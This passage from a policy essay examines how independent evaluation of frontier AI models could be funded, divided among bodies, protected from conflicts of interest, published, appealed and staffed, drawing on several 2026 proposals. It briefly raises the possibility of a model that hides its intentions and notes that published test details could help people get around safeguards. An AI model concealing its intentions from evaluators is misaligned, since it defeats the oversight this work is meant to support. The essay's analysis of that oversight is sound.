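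*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is less definite about who should pay auditors. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Many of its authors work at organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and their field would grow if governments adopted the paper's proposals.

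Pooling has some support among developers, and Anthropic has endorsed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But a voluntary pool would be fragile because developers could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation decisions, is funded through a trust that Meta cannot revoke, but it still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

The usual objection to compulsory evaluation is its cost. If five evaluators each work for 20 business days at $1,500 a day and use $30,000 of computing, an evaluation costs $180,000. Repeating a fifth of all evaluations would raise the average to $216,000. That is about 0.04% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, but nearly 11% for one that takes in $2 million. Either charging fees that rise with a company's size or exempting models that pose little risk would deal with most of this problem.

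For large developers, delaying a release costs far more than the evaluation fee. A model that would earn $1 billion a year brings in about $77 million in four weeks. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to press for shorter evaluations even if they no longer chose the evaluator, so the body that assigns the work should also decide how much time the work needs.

### Dividing the work between bodies

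Nguyen and colleagues would, from the start, have different bodies write safety specifications, build shared testing tools and evaluate models. A body that did all three might hesitate to report that its own test was faulty. OpenAI did discredit two coding benchmarks it had promoted, but a regulator cannot count on every organisation to do the same.

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need evaluation, standards bodies to set the criteria, evaluators to report findings, and regulators or courts to decide what follows from them. Another body would license the evaluators and inspect samples of their work. Each inspection would end in one of three decisions: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient. An evaluator that drew an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

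This is much like accepting, correcting or returning a developer's assessment, but it applies to the evaluator's work, so a regulator would still have to rule on the developer's assessment.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. They take the idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies.

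Complete separation has drawbacks. Thurnherr and colleagues note that people who interpret a score may need to know in detail how the test was built. Each extra body also adds time. Kalkar and colleagues' design includes separate organisations for licensing evaluators, certifying individuals, validating methods, managing the money and settling disputes, many of which do not exist yet. They also report that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a dispute that passed through several of these bodies could outlast the model it was about. A new system could start with a licensing body, a separately governed fund and an appeals panel, and leave the other functions to existing institutions.

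A body also needs control over the resources its job requires. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the test and the main analysis, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Across the 12 projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, funding or model access achieved at most partial independence.

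A regulator in Kenya's position could return an assessment if it found a gap. To correct the result, it would need somewhere to run the model and permission to run tests without the developer approving each one.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Financial conflicts are the easiest to regulate. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move in either direction between auditing and industry. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member owned shares in it, and bar evaluation firms from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts financial auditors in a similar way, because a consulting contract can be worth more to an auditor than the audit fee.

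Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who can do the work. A firm that had to wait two years before hiring a former OpenAI engineer might struggle to find anyone who understood OpenAI's systems. It makes sense to prohibit current financial ties now and lengthen cooling-off periods as more people enter the field, much as the Future of Life Institute proposed for the EU's independent experts.

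Disclosure also does not reveal every bias. Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional and social circles and hold similar views about AI risk, so an evaluator with no financial interest could still miss a danger that people in those circles consider unimportant. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which slip simulated cases into routine work. A licensing body could send evaluators a mock assessment that leaves out the token budget and count how many ask for it.

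### Access and publication

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators, before testing, to write a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the information they need. The licensing body would check that the requests were proportionate. A developer that objected to a request could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator with binding powers would settle any remaining dispute. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms.

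Without such a procedure, the developer decides how much access is enough. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues consider vague. They also report that Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on the company that had built the system and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which hindered later audits. A regulator that questions a business using someone else's AI model could have the same problem unless the law also requires the model's developer to answer.

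Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A leaked model could help a competitor or a criminal, and published test details could help people get around safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises. But stricter security would slow the work and exclude some small evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has established how much protection is appropriate.

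Secrecy does not justify letting a developer suppress an evaluator's conclusion. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators that keep full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The letter also asks developers to give several groups the same access that their own safety staff have. When several groups have access, a developer can less easily punish one of them for an unwelcome finding by shutting it out.

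The 2026 proposals all deal with secrecy by giving different readers different versions of the report. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court where action is needed. The public would get a statement of the result, what the evaluators tested and the limits of the work. Nguyen and colleagues add a classified version for findings about dangerous capabilities. They want to define what it covers before the first such finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

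Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. This distinction can be hard to apply. For example, a developer might describe the evaluator's choice of a larger token budget as a factual error. Publishing the developer's reply next to the evaluator's conclusion would let readers judge such disputes themselves.

### The right to report "insufficient evidence"

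Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, with the evaluator required to state what it could not assess and why. If an evaluator can only pass or fail a model, it may be tempted to pass one whose developer withholds logs, because it has found nothing wrong. A developer with something to hide would then benefit from sharing less.

In the imagined case, an evaluator that did not know the token budget could report that it had too little evidence to judge the cyber risk. The regulator would then have a documented reason to return the assessment or correct its conclusion.

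A finding of "insufficient evidence" needs a consequence. If a developer can release a model after such a finding, it may prefer that outcome to a report of danger. The regulator should presume that the model stays off the market, or within tested limits, until the developer supplies the missing evidence. Timid evaluators could also use the finding to avoid blame for a difficult judgement. Requiring them to say which evidence would have settled the question would make this harder.

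### Staff and appeals

All these powers depend on people who could earn far more working for a developer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend offering stable careers, and scholarships in exchange for public service, as US intelligence agencies do to compete with private employers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body might be outside government, partly to avoid salary caps and political pressure. That would make hiring easier but weaken democratic control, so a public authority should still approve the body's budget and standards, and the government should keep the power to stop a release.

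Paying public testers more would cost little compared with what is at stake in their decisions. If a regulator paid 200 specialists $200,000 a year more than the normal public scale, the extra cost would be $40 million a year, about half of what the imagined $1 billion model earns in four weeks. A levy on large developers could cover it without giving any one of them control over salaries.

Developers need a way to challenge mistakes, particularly when a regulator corrects a result. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical disputes to a panel of licensed evaluators who had no part in the original work. The panel could rerun a disputed test, which most courts could not do. The pool would pay for the panel, and the record would continue to show any disagreement the panel could not resolve.

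An appeal should not automatically lift a restriction on a model, or developers would have a reason to appeal every time. Evaluators, employees and outside researchers should also be able to ask for a review, since developers will not challenge errors in their own favour. Kalkar and colleagues partly meet this need by letting credible complaints trigger an inspection of an evaluator's work.

### Evaluating with immature methods

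A further objection is that nobody knows how to evaluate advanced AI well enough to base legal decisions on the results. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is unsettled, because benchmarks become too easy, reports leave out uncertainty, and models change after the tests. They still want a new body to start work, provided it says openly that confidence in its early evaluations is provisional.

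Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to express that confidence. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more access and relies less on the company's word. Only the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. A regulator that accepts an assessment today should therefore not claim that anyone has ruled out such deception.

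Kalkar and colleagues would introduce legal requirements gradually, beginning with properties that evaluators can already measure reliably. This would spare developers meaningless tests, but the most serious dangers may be the hardest to measure. If a regulator waited for a validated test of whether a model hides its intentions, developers could release several generations of models in the meantime. For such dangers, the regulator can instead require developers to justify their conclusions and let evaluators report that the evidence is insufficient.

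Legal requirements can also encourage people to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for evaluators to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing, which companies may use to reassure the public without really looking for problems. Making evaluations mandatory would not be enough, because the Gujarat audits were compulsory and still largely worthless until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

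Because models change so quickly, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, so that an update would not leave an outdated certificate in place. But a developer can follow a documented process and still test a model with too small a token budget, so evaluators would also have to test a sample of the models that the process had approved.
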